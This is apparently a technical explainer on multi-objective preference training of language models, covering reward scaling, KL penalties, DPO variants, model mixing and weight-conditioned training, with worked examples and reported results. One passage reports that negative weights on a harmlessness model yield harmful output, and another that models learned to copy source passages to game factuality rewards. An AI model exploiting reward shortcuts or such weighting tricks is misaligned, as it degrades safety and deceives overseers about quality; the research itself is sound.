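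Standardising can even increase the influence of an objective that the model already meets almost every time. Suppose 15 of 16 answers have the right format and 8 are correct. After standardising, the one badly formatted answer has a format score of −3.9, while each wrong answer has a correctness score of only −1, so the formatting error has the strongest effect on training.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight of each standardised reward as its average approaches its maximum. They multiply the weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of its possible range that the reward has reached and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 0.75, a reward at 95% of its range keeps 11% of its weight, and one at 50% keeps 59%.

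In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model was trained for correctness and short answers, then tested on four mathematics benchmarks. The base model averaged 47.8% accuracy and 2,212 tokens per answer. GRPO reduced these to 33.2% and 834 tokens, and GDPO reduced them to 42.6% and 487 tokens. The new method raised average accuracy to 49.9% and shortened answers to 856 tokens, but even with this method, accuracy on AIME problems fell from 50.0% to 28.3%.

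This correction assumes that an objective far from its maximum can still improve. A noisy or badly designed metric may never get near its maximum. It would then keep more of its weight than an objective the model has nearly mastered, even if the model could gain little from optimising that metric.

### Finding the cause

A developer can collect most of the evidence before training, by sampling several answers to each prompt from the base model and scoring them on every objective. For each objective, the log should include:

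- the average score
- the typical spread of scores between answers to the same prompt
- the correlation with each other objective and with the combined score
- the average gap between the preferred and rejected answers in the training pairs.

During training, each checkpoint needs a score for every objective on held-out prompts, alongside the base model's score and the best score so far. It also helps to log response length and ratings from a judge not used in training, and to read some of the outputs. A short run on each objective alone, with the same settings, shows what happens without the others.

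| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| One reward's spread, times its weight, is several times the others', and the combined score follows it almost exactly | Scale | Standardise the rewards and train again |
| Rewards remain negatively correlated after standardising, and training on either objective alone lowers the other | Conflict | Decide which trade-off is acceptable, or set a minimum for one objective |
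| One objective nears its maximum early while another dips, and moderate changes in weight do little | An easy objective | Reward the easy objective only when the harder one is met, or reduce its weight as it nears its maximum |
| A metric rises while the independent judge's ratings fall or the outputs look wrong | A faulty metric | Repair the metric before changing any weights |
| An objective falls even when the model trains on it alone | Unstable training | Lower the learning rate or stop earlier |

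Several causes can occur together. In the translation experiments, the readability metric was faulty and also had too much influence. Reading the outputs should come first, because a faulty metric also makes its correlations with the other objectives misleading.

An earlier checkpoint can help if it scores higher than the base model on the harmed metric. In the competition mathematics runs with linear weighting, stopping when accuracy peaked would have kept it at about 0.50 instead of 0.36, but would have given up later gains in the other objectives. In the programming run, every later checkpoint had a lower pass rate than the base model, so the developer would have to change the rewards, the weights or the data.

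## How the tie to the base model limits drift

Raising β can reduce losses like these, because it keeps the trained model closer to the base model. But a single KL penalty covers all the objectives, and it depends only on how far the model moves. In the two-answer example from the first section, the base model gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Shifting to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a KL divergence of 0.193 nats, and so does shifting to 0.2 and 0.8. If the first answer complies with a dangerous request and the second refuses it, the penalty is the same whether the model becomes more harmful or more harmless.

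### What a KL value guarantees

The KL divergence does limit how much any one objective can change. Let δ be the total variation distance between the trained and base models, which is the amount of probability that has to move between answers to turn one distribution into the other. If an objective's scores span a range R, moving δ of probability changes its average by at most R · δ. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most √(KL/2), so

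|change in average r_i| ≤ R_i · √(KL/2).

The same bound holds over many prompts if the KL divergence is averaged over them. At an average of 0.02 nats, an objective scored from 0 to 1 can change by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the limit is 1, the whole range, so the bound doesn't restrict the change at 2 nats or above.

Trained language models often have a KL divergence of more than 2 nats from their base model. Zhou and colleagues compared their MODPO models with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. They chose n so that ln n − (n − 1)/n matched the mean KL divergence of the MODPO models. At β = 0.5 this gave n = 64 after rounding, which implies a divergence of about 3.2 nats. At β = 0.1 the required n was impractically large, so they used 128 instead, and the models' divergence must have been above 3.9 nats. The RLHF runs of Bai and colleagues reached much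 higher divergences, though typically below 100 nats.

A sharper bound uses the base model's own average. For a score between 0 and 1, training can move the average from μ to m only if the KL divergence is at least

m · ln(m/μ) + (1 − m) · ln((1 − m)/(1 − μ)).

If the base model's harmlessness is 0.95, reducing it to zero takes at least 3.0 nats of KL divergence from the base model. This gives some protection, but 2 nats are enough to reduce harmlessness to 0.18.

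### Similar distances, different outcomes

The three answers to a risky request show that the distance determines little. Their rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness were (1, 0) for A, (0.4, 0.4) for B and (0, 1) for C. Multiplying helpfulness by three while keeping the equal weights changes the weighted rewards to 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5, so the sum favours full compliance. The table gives the best policy for several values of β, starting from a base model that gives each answer a probability of 1/3 and has an average harmlessness of 0.47.

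| Helpfulness scale | β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | KL (nats) | Average harmlessness | Largest change Pinsker allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Tripled | 10 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Tripled | 3 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Tripled | 1 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Tripled | 0.1 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 1.09 | near 0 | 0.74 |

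The models in the first and fourth rows are almost the same distance from the base model, but harmlessness has risen slightly in one and fallen by more than a third in the other. With the tripled scale, harmlessness falls below the base model's level at every β, because the answers with higher weighted rewards are always the less harmless ones. A larger β only makes the fall smaller.

It is also possible to bound the change directly in terms of β. By the covariance law from the previous section, the average of r_i changes at a rate of Cov(r_i, s) as 1/β rises from zero. A covariance is never larger than a quarter of the product of the two ranges, so with S as the range of s,

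|change in average r_i| ≤ R_i · S / (4β).

If both ranges are 1, a guarantee of 0.1 requires β = 2.5. DPO developers commonly use β between 0.1 and 0.5, where this bound guarantees little or nothing.

### Why DPO's tie is weaker than an explicit penalty

Those figures are for training that maximises the penalised reward exactly. DPO's loss contains only margins on training pairs and no KL divergence, which weakens the tie to the base model in two ways.

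If a pair's labels always favour the same answer, its target margin is infinite at every β. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this effectively weakens the KL regularisation that β should impose. β still controls how fast the log-probability gap shifts towards the better answer. After a shift of h, the gradient is proportional to β · σ(−βh). At h = 4, the factor σ(−βh) has dropped from 0.50 to 0.40 with β = 0.1 and to 0.12 with β = 0.5. In the simplest case, h grows roughly as log(t)/β over t training steps, so it keeps increasing, but more and more slowly.

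The other weakness concerns answers outside the training pairs. Suppose the base model gives probabilities of 0.45 to y_w, 0.45 to y_l and 0.10 to a third answer that appears in no pair. Consider two trained models:

| Model | P(y_w) | P(y_l) | P(third answer) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 2.10 |

Both models make y_w twice as likely as y_l, so they have the same margin and the same DPO loss. An explicit penalty would be about 40 times larger for the second model. The DPO loss neither favours the second model nor rules it out, so which model training produces depends on how the network generalises. With several objectives, the third answer might be one that none of the annotators would accept.

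### Changing the loss or the divergence

Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to remove the first weakness. It maximises the probability of winning a comparison, instead of a Bradley-Terry reward, minus the KL penalty. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* gives the loss for one pair, which in the notation used here is

(m − 1/2)².

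A pair whose labels always favour y_1 now has a target margin of 1/2, and going past it raises the loss. If annotators prefer y_1 with probability p, the target is p − 1/2. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the best policy, which multiplies each base probability by exp(u(y)/β) and rescales, where u(y) is the answer's average probability of beating a sampled alternative. (That paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.) Since u lies between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds between two answers by at most e^(1/β).

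IPO also makes loss weighting simpler. With weights w and 1 − w, the target is w · (p_1 − 1/2) + (1 − w) · (p_2 − 1/2), the weighted average of the two objectives' targets. For a pair with directly opposed labels and w = 0.8, the target is 0.3, which multiplies the odds by about 20 at β = 0.1. DPO's target for the same pair multiplies them by about a million.

The evidence for IPO is mixed. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback* reports that DPO overfitted in an artificial choice problem where IPO did not. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* attributes the difference to IPO's squared loss, which discourages large changes in the log-probability ratios of the training pairs. But the loss may not limit changes on other prompts. In *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, training on Anthropic's Helpful and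 Harmless dialogues with either DPO or IPO significantly lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on two sets of mathematics problems. Another method, which added an explicit penalty for diverging from the reference model, maintained the scores.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is too weak a penalty. They note that several studies have found model quality falling under both RLHF and DPO as the policy drifts from the base model, a problem known as over-optimisation. They attribute this to poor coverage, because preference pairs contain few examples of answers that the base model rarely gives. The estimated rewards of those answers can be badly wrong, and the KL penalty doesn't do enough to keep the policy from exploiting the errors.

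Suppose the base model gives a particular answer once in a million samples. If training moves all the probability onto that answer, the KL divergence from the base model is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.4, so overestimating the answer's reward by 2 would be enough to outweigh it. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of π/π_ref over the trained model's answers, minus 1. For the same move it is about a million, so the penalty at β = 0.1 would be about 100,000.

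Huang and colleagues build a combination of the two divergences into DPO by changing one line. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of π/π_ref with the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the base model covers the target policy, not on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. They also prove that a popular alternative, adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the DPO loss, lacks this guarantee for general models.

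Their theorem implies that the trained model is never much worse than the base model on the reward used in training. If that reward is a weighted sum, the guarantee applies only to the sum, so harmlessness can still fall as long as helpfulness rises enough to make up for it.

### Rewards and KL divergence in MODPO

Zhou and colleagues treated a low KL divergence as an extra objective when they compared MODPO with multi-objective RLHF. They trained models at helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, tested them every tenth of an epoch, and plotted the two rewards against each other and each reward against KL divergence.

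At β = 0.1, the two methods reached similar rewards for a given KL divergence, so MODPO's results did not come from drifting further from the base model. At β = 0.5, MODPO had a clearer advantage in rewards but also a slightly higher KL divergence, which may account for some of that advantage.

The MODPO paper does not compare distance from the base model for loss weighting or averaged models, on the grounds that those methods optimise a different objective. The experiment therefore does not show how much of MODPO's lead over loss weighting came from moving further from the base model. MODPO and loss weighting have different target margins even with the same β, so there is no reason to expect them to move equally far.

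The tie also allowed shortcuts. In the question-answering experiment, which used β = 0.5, some models with a high weight on factuality or completeness learned to copy passages from the source text, which avoids factual errors and omissions. A base model that has the passage in its prompt probably doesn't give the copied text a very low probability, so the KL penalty would do little to discourage copying.

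### Does a larger β reduce gradient conflict?

Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest that DPO itself can reduce gradient conflict, because the KL term pulls all the objectives towards the same base model, especially when β is large. They used β = 0.5 throughout and report no measurement of this effect. The form of the DPO gradient gives reasons to doubt their suggestion.

The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is −β · σ(−m) · v, where m is the pair's margin and v is the gradient of log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). Every margin is zero at the start of training, so σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair and β scales all the gradients equally. At that point, β therefore doesn't affect the angles between the objectives' gradients or MGDA's coefficients.

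Later in training, a larger β can increase the conflict. Suppose the data consist of two pairs whose v vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and two objectives agree on one pair and are opposed on the other. At the start, the cosine similarity between the objectives' gradients is 0 (1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions). Suppose the log-probability gap on the agreed pair then shifts by 4 and the gap on the opposed pair stays the same. With β = 0.1, the agreed pair's factor falls to 0.40 and the similarity to −0.22. With β = 0.5, the factor falls to 0.12 and the similarity to −0.89. The same shift reduces the agreed pair's share of each gradient more when β is larger, so the opposed pair accounts for more of it.

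An explicit KL penalty adds the same vector to every objective's gradient, which gives the objectives a shared pull toward the base model. This pull is zero until the model moves away from the base model. DPO produces a similar shared pull when labels are noisy. For example, if annotators prefer one response in a pair 95% of the time on helpfulness and 20% of the time on harmlessness, the separate target margins are 2.94 and −1.39. Both objectives pull the model back if its margin exceeds 2.94, but reaching that margin takes a log-probability shift of 29 at β = 0.1 and only 6 at β = 0.5. Between the two targets, where training starts, the objectives pull in opposite directions at any β.

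A larger β can limit the damage from conflicting objectives by keeping the model closer to the base model, but there is little reason to expect it to make the objectives' gradients agree more. One could test this directly by recording the cosine similarity between the gradients in runs with several values of β and comparing checkpoints with equal KL divergence from the base model.

### A separate KL budget for each objective

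If one penalty can't distinguish between objectives, a natural alternative is to give each its own. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, did this for robotics and simulated control with a method called MO-MPO. Instead of a weight, the developer gives each objective a budget ε_k. One update has three steps:

1. Estimate the long-run reward of each action under each objective separately.
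2. For each objective, find the policy that most improves it while staying within ε_k nats of the previous policy. This multiplies the previous probabilities by exp(reward/η_k), with the temperature η_k set so that the policy meets the budget.
3. Fit one new policy to all of these single-objective policies, with a further limit on the total change.

Each objective k has its own temperature η_k, which has the same role as β. If one objective's rewards are multiplied by 20, its temperature also rises 20-fold and the result is unchanged. Standardising the rewards gives similar protection against differences in scale, but MO-MPO readjusts at every step and allows unequal preferences between objectives.

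In the three-answer example, a budget of 0.02 nats per policy gives the helpfulness policy probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and the harmlessness policy the same probabilities in reverse order. Their average is 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. Average harmlessness rises very slightly, whether or not helpfulness has been tripled.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested the rescaling on a problem with two objectives and three actions, one best for each objective and one a compromise. With balanced rewards, MO-MPO and a weighted sum chose the same actions. After they multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20, the weighted sum chose that objective's best action with equal weights and even with a weight of 0.9 on the other objective. MO-MPO's choices did not change.

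A similar test used a simulated humanoid that had to run fast while saving energy. When the energy penalty was ten times the normal one, policies trained on a weighted sum no longer ran well, but policies trained with MO-MPO still did. MO-MPO's hypervolume was 2.7 times that of the weighted sum, compared with 1.2 times under the normal penalty. MO-MPO had no advantage on a task with aligned, similarly scaled objectives. Its hypervolume was lower than the weighted sum's when the task was to imitate recorded human movement, where the objectives mostly agree.

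MO-MPO's budgets limit how far each update moves the model from the previous policy, not from a fixed base model. If every update stays within 0.02 nats, an objective scored from 0 to 1 can lose at most 0.1 per update, but ten updates could in principle take its score from 1 to 0. A language model developer who used such budgets would still need to track the distance from the original model.

The same group later replaced the budgets with weights. In *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021) still compute a separate policy for each objective, but apply the developer's weights when fitting the final policy to these policies. They find weights easier to interpret, and the method no longer depends on meeting each budget exactly. They also treat staying close to an earlier policy as another objective with its own weight.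 They observe that a single trade-off between closeness and reward usually doesn't suit every task, which is a reason to try several values of β.

### Floors under the secondary objectives

A budget limits movement, but a developer who wants to prevent harm usually cares about the level of an objective. In MOPO, the constrained method whose artificial test appeared earlier, Agnihotri and colleagues choose one primary objective and set floors for the others. They

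maximise (primary win rate) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to (win rate on objective k) ≥ b_k,

where τ has the role of β and a win rate is the average probability of beating a sampled alternative. If the alternatives come from the base model, a floor of 0.5 means that the trained model must not lose to the base model on average.

Each floor has a multiplier λ_k, which rises while the model is below the floor and falls while it is above. For fixed multipliers, the problem is again a weighted sum, with weight 1 on the primary objective and λ_k on each of the others, so setting floors is a way of finding the weights. Because win rates estimated from a finite dataset can be too optimistic, MOPO applies the floor to a pessimistic estimate.

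In the tripled example, with β = 1 and equal weights of 0.5, helpfulness rises from 1.40 to 1.93 and harmlessness falls from the base model's 0.47 to 0.30. Setting a floor on harmlessness at 0.47 raises its weight from 0.5 to about 1.47, and helpfulness then reaches only 1.44. Lowering β to 0.1 with this floor increases helpfulness to 1.59 without reducing average harmlessness. However, the model achieves this by answering A or C 98% of the time, so a floor on the average still permits many fully harmful answers.

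In practice, MOPO relaxes both safeguards. At regular intervals it replaces the reference model with a recent version of the trained model, much as BalancedDPO does. It also resets each floor to a fixed fraction of the level the trained model recently reached. If that fraction were 0.9 and an objective fell to its floor every time, the floor would drop to about 35% of its original level after ten resets. A developer who needs a firm minimum would need to set it in advance and keep it unchanged.

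Agnihotri and colleagues fine-tuned phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness. The table gives normalised rewards for MOPO, MODPO, ordinary RLHF on helpfulness alone, and Rewards-in-Context, which puts the desired reward levels in the prompt.

| Method | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on helpfulness | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
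| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |

MOPO beat MODPO on all three objectives and had the best balance overall, although Rewards-in-Context scored slightly higher on harmlessness. The comparison leaves out the untrained model's scores and the KL divergences, so it doesn't show whether the floors kept every objective above its starting level or how far each method moved the model.

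### Training without a base model

Some methods drop the tie altogether. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, replace the log-ratio in the DPO loss with the average log-probability per token under the trained model alone. For each objective, the loss is −log σ of

β · [log π(y_w|x_k)/|y_w| − log π(y_l|x_k)/|y_l|],

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and x_k is the prompt with a description of objective k and the answers' scores added. The method adds up these losses with weights that it samples at each step, based on how confidently the model predicts the answers. This saves the memory and computation that a second model needs. Here β only scales the loss, and no term refers to the starting model, so the learning rate and the number of steps are the main limits on drift.

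Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models for helpfulness, correctness and instruction following. The table gives percentage win rates against GPT-4 on two benchmarks of general instructions. SimPO and ORPO are single-objective methods that also use no base model.

| Method | Uses a base model | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B | Arena-Hard, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 41.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 66.8 |
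| MODPO | Yes | 52.8 | 63.4 | 55.7 | 68.8 |
| SimPO | No | 56.1 | 64.2 | 58.6 | 67.8 |
| ORPO | No | 13.1 | 27.4 | 18.8 | 34.2 |
| AMoPO | No | 58.5 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 73.4 |

AMoPO had the best result in every column, so a model can do well on these benchmarks without a tie to its base model. ORPO also lacks this tie but scored very low, which suggests that the details of the loss matter more than whether it uses a base model. For the 7B model, SimPO achieved most of AMoPO's gain over DPO, and AMoPO did slightly better with sampled weights than with fixed equal weights on AlpacaEval 2 but slightly worse on Arena-Hard.

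The three objectives in this experiment mostly rise together, and none of the benchmarks measures harmlessness or skills outside the training data. Liu and colleagues report that the trained 7B model gave more unexpected or invented details than the 14B one, which they attribute to its smaller size.

### Choosing β and a stopping point

A developer can estimate the effect of β before training, using the base model's answers. For small movements, the covariance law gives a change in an objective's average of about Cov(r_i, s)/β, and the best policy's KL divergence from the base model is about Var(s)/(2β²). In the tripled example at β = 3, the estimates are a divergence of 0.010 nats and a fall in harmlessness of 0.054, both very close to the exact values. At β = 0.1, the estimated divergence is 8.8 nats but the true value is 1.09, so the formulas are useful only for settings that keep the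 policy close to the base model. For DPO on hard labels, they are just a starting point for the following procedure.

1. **Set a floor for each objective.** The base model's score on held-out prompts is a natural choice. Allow for noise: with 400 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.3, the average has a standard error of 0.015, so a fall of 0.02 may be chance.
2. **Check the direction.** If an important objective has a clearly negative covariance with the weighted score, correct the scales or the weights first. In the tripled example, keeping the fall in harmlessness to 0.05 through β alone would require β of about 3, and helpfulness would gain only about 0.17 on its scale of 0 to 3. Undoing the tripling removes the fall altogether.
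3. **Train at several values of β,** for example 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and save checkpoints often. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes DPO as highly sensitive to this choice. It cites work on a variant called β-DPO, which found that pairs with a large difference in quality need a higher β to avoid overfitting, so a new dataset may need a new value.
4. **Measure the KL divergence on new answers.** Sample from the trained model at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, add up log π − log π_ref over the tokens of each answer, and average over answers. The log-ratios of the training pairs don't measure this, because the trained model may now write quite different answers. Include some prompts unrelated to the training data.
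5. **Plot every objective against KL divergence.** Comparing runs at the same KL divergence separates methods that use their movement well from those that simply move further.
6. **Keep the best checkpoint that is above every floor.** Stop a run once an objective has stayed below its floor for several checkpoints. One low score may be noise, or a temporary dip of the kind that the covariance example produced.

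If no checkpoint at any β improves the main objective while staying above the floors, a larger β will only move the model closer to the base model. The developer then has to change the weights, add a constraint or collect pairs in which the preferred response is better on both objectives.

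## Serving many trade-offs without retraining

A developer may not know the right weights in advance, and different users may want different ones. Training a separate model for every set of weights becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows. If weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide them between two objectives, 66 between three and 1,001 between five. The alternatives are to train one model per objective and combine them afterwards, or to train a single model that takes the weights as an input.

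### Combining the models' outputs

Suppose a developer trains one model per objective, all from the same base model and with the same β, and each is the best policy for its own reward. By the single-reward solution, each model is

π_i(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r_i(y)/β) / Z_i.

Now raise each model's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results. If the weights sum to one, the powers of π_ref multiply back to π_ref, and the rewards add up in the exponent:

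π_1(y)^(w_1) · … · π_n(y)^(w_n) = π_ref(y) · exp((w_1 · r_1(y) + … + w_n · r_n(y))/β) / (Z_1^(w_1) · … · Z_n^(w_n)).

The denominator is the same for every answer, so after rescaling, the product is exactly the best policy for the weighted reward. Changing the weights needs no training and no access to the rewards.

In the example pair, annotators prefer y_1 to y_2 95% of the time for helpfulness and 20% of the time for harmlessness. If β is 1 and the base model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the helpfulness model gives y_1 a probability of 0.95 and the harmlessness model gives it 0.20. With equal weights, the geometric means of the two models' probabilities are √(0.95 × 0.20) = 0.436 for y_1 and √(0.05 × 0.80) = 0.200 for y_2. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.685 and 0.315. The log-odds of y_1 are then 0.78, which is the reward-weighting target. Averaging the two models' probabilities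 for y_1 would give 0.575, which is the loss-weighting result.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this identity into a decoding method called MOD. Rescaling over all possible answers is infeasible, so MOD applies the identity one token at a time. It takes a weighted average of the models' log-probabilities for each possible next token and picks the token with the highest average. This is an approximation, because it ignores whether the models' predictions will agree later in the answer.

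For example, suppose two models both start an answer with token a 60% of the time and token b 40% of the time. After b, both always finish the same way. After a, one model chooses ending c 90% of the time and the other chooses ending d 90% of the time. With equal weights, the products for the complete answers are 0.18 for a-c, 0.18 for a-d and 0.40 for the answer that starts with b. The exact rule therefore starts with b 53% of the time, while the token-by-token rule picks a.

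The models also have to be close to optimal. Shi and colleagues bound the loss from imperfect models, but the bound depends on the largest error in any answer's log-probability, and this error can be large for long answers. With DPO on hard labels, a model trained for longer can have larger margins, which give it more influence at the same weight.

In experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, MOD generally gave better trade-offs than averaging their parameters. With three equally weighted objectives, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. On BeaverTails, where it combined DPO models, MOD was slightly behind MODPO, which needs a new training run for each set of weights. The experiments used greedy decoding, which ruled out measuring the KL divergence from the base model.

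MOD can also combine models of different sizes if they share a tokenizer, although the identity no longer applies because their base models differ. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1 on a coding test, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone. With equal weights it scored 22.0, lower than any of the three models separately.

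The identity also holds for negative weights, so anyone who can set the weights freely can use a harmlessness model to make answers more harmful. When Shi and colleagues set the weight on harmlessness to −4 and the weight on helpfulness to 5, the harmlessness score was −14.9, compared with −8.3 for the helpfulness model alone, and the combination enthusiastically answered a question about arson.

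### Averaging the models' parameters

MOD runs every model for every token. Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids this by using the developer's weights to average the parameters of the single-objective models into one ordinary model. A DPO soup does the same with models trained by DPO.

No identity like the one above supports averaging parameters, because a network's outputs are not linear in its parameters. For example, if a network multiplies two parameters together, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give 1, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Shi and colleagues point out that attention layers have this kind of symmetry. They also prove that, under a KL penalty, in some cases no average of the parameters gives the best policy for the weighted reward.

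Averaging can still work when the models stay close to a common starting point. The outputs change almost linearly for small changes in the parameters, so averaging the parameters is roughly the same as averaging the log-probabilities. The approximation gets worse as the models move apart, which is more likely when their objectives conflict.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, therefore filter the data before training the models. For each preference pair, they standardise the reward gaps between the better and worse answers and put them in a vector g. They keep the pair if

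(g_1 + … + g_n) / (√n · ‖g‖)

is above a threshold. The score is 1 when all the gaps are equal and positive. With two objectives, a threshold of 0.71 keeps only pairs on which both objectives favour the better answer, which is the unanimity rule. With three, guaranteeing unanimity takes a threshold of about 0.82.

They then run DPO separately for each objective and average the parameters. The table gives reward-model scores for Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, with a threshold of 0.7 and β = 0.1.

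| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 2.37 | −2.56 |
| DPO on harmlessness | −1.62 | 1.12 |
| Average of these two | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| DPO on filtered helpfulness pairs | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| DPO on filtered harmlessness pairs | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| VC-Soup | 2.20 | 0.57 |

Filtering accounts for much of the improvement. Even without averaging, the model trained on filtered helpfulness pairs beats the plain average on both objectives. But filtering also narrows the range of trade-offs. No filtered model reaches ordinary DPO's 1.12 for harmlessness, and Xu and colleagues found that the front became shorter as they raised the threshold. The unfiltered models may be better for a user who wants an extreme trade-off.

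With honesty added as a third objective, VC-Soup scored 0.11 on harmlessness, while plain averaging scored −1.38 and MODPO −1.58, both below the base model. Loss weighting scored higher than VC-Soup on harmlessness, at 0.46, but lower on helpfulness and honesty. The test used only 200 prompts per dataset, so the smaller differences may be noise.

### Moving back towards the base model

The base model is itself the best policy for a reward of zero, so it can be one of the models in the product. Giving the trained model a weight of λ and the base model 1 − λ produces

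π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π(y)^λ, which is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(λ · r(y)/β).

Multiplying a tuned model's log-ratios to the base model by λ gives the best policy at a coefficient of β/λ, so a weight of 0.5 is equivalent to doubling β, without retraining. Ren and colleagues prove the corresponding result for DPO losses. Doubling β while halving every log-ratio leaves the margins, and therefore the loss, unchanged. In their web-page ranking experiments, rescaling the outputs produced Pareto fronts similar to those from retraining at a different β.

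If training has moved a model's probabilities for two answers from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, an equal mixture with the base model gives 0.667 and 0.333. This reduces the KL divergence from the base model from 0.193 to 0.057 nats. For long answers, mixing again requires a token-by-token approximation, and both models have to run. Averaging the two models' parameters avoids running both, but it is guaranteed only as an approximation for small changes.

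Like a larger β, mixing in the base model reduces every gain along with every loss. In the three-answer example with tripled helpfulness, giving the model trained at β = 1 a weight of one third has the same effect as training at β = 3. Harmlessness recovers from 0.30 to 0.41, but helpfulness drops from 1.93 to 1.57. Mixing is a quick way to test whether a larger β would be enough, but it can't correct badly chosen weights on the objectives.

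### Training one model on many sets of weights

Ren and colleagues' method, COS-DPO, trains a single model that takes the weights as an input. Each training step draws a set of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over positive numbers that sum to one, then gives them to the model and minimises the weighted sum of the DPO losses. The distribution's concentration parameter determines whether the draws are mostly balanced (above 1), spread evenly over all possible weightings (1) or mostly extreme (below 1).

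Because a language model takes tokens as input, COS-DPO supplies the objective weights through eight trainable vectors placed before the prompt. Small networks convert the weights into a mask that scales these vectors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with a reproduction of the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca, training took 2.4 hours, compared with 4.8 hours for a DPO soup and 26.2 hours for separate loss-weighting runs for 11 sets of weights.

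COS-DPO matched the separate runs' hypervolume of 0.169 with much less computation, while the soup reached 0.143. These figures are based on errors in predicting the preference labels, not on the quality of new answers. If the errors are DPO losses, as the training objective suggests, the base model would score 0.693 on both objectives and have a hypervolume of 0.166. In that case, neither COS-DPO nor separate training improved much on the base model by this measure.

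Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, write the weights into the prompt as text. For each prompt, their method, MO-ODPO, does the following:

1. Draw a set of weights and add them to the prompt.
2. Have the current model write two answers.
3. Score both answers with a reward model for each objective, and label the one with the higher weighted total as better.
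4. Take an ordinary DPO step on that pair.

This is summed-score labelling on fresh answers. The same two answers can get opposite labels under different weights without contradiction, because the prompts differ. If one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness and the other scores 0.4 and 0.9, the preferred answer switches at a helpfulness weight of 0.58. Other pairs switch at other weights, so the model can learn gradual differences even though each label only records which answer is preferred.

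Gupta and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models on dialogues and summaries with β = 0.01. MO-ODPO had a better Pareto front than rewarded soups and two other methods that put information about the objectives in the prompt. Soups of online-DPO models scored higher on each individual objective but gave worse compromises between objectives. MO-ODPO also beat every baseline when a Gemini model judged the answers.

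The choice of training weights mattered a great deal. On dialogues, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights made the model give nearly the same trade-off whatever the prompt specified.

Later researchers had more trouble with the method. Lee and colleagues reimplemented it on Llama-2-7B, training a small set of added parameters, and the Pareto front stayed collapsed over four epochs. They suspect that the method depends on how well the starting model already responds to such instructions. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that the rewards of MO-ODPO's answers overlapped heavily between different sets of weights. They add a loss term that makes each answer less likely under weights other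 than those that produced it.

### Choosing the training weights adversarially

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed distribution of weights with one that adapts during training. Their method, MAESTRO, also puts the weights in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". It starts with a uniform Dirichlet distribution. At each iteration it samples eight prompts with weights, scores the model's answers, and shifts the distribution towards weights where the weighted score is low. For this shift, it compares each reward with the others in the batch, so a reward with a larger scale doesn't dominate. It then uses PPO to train the model on 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution.

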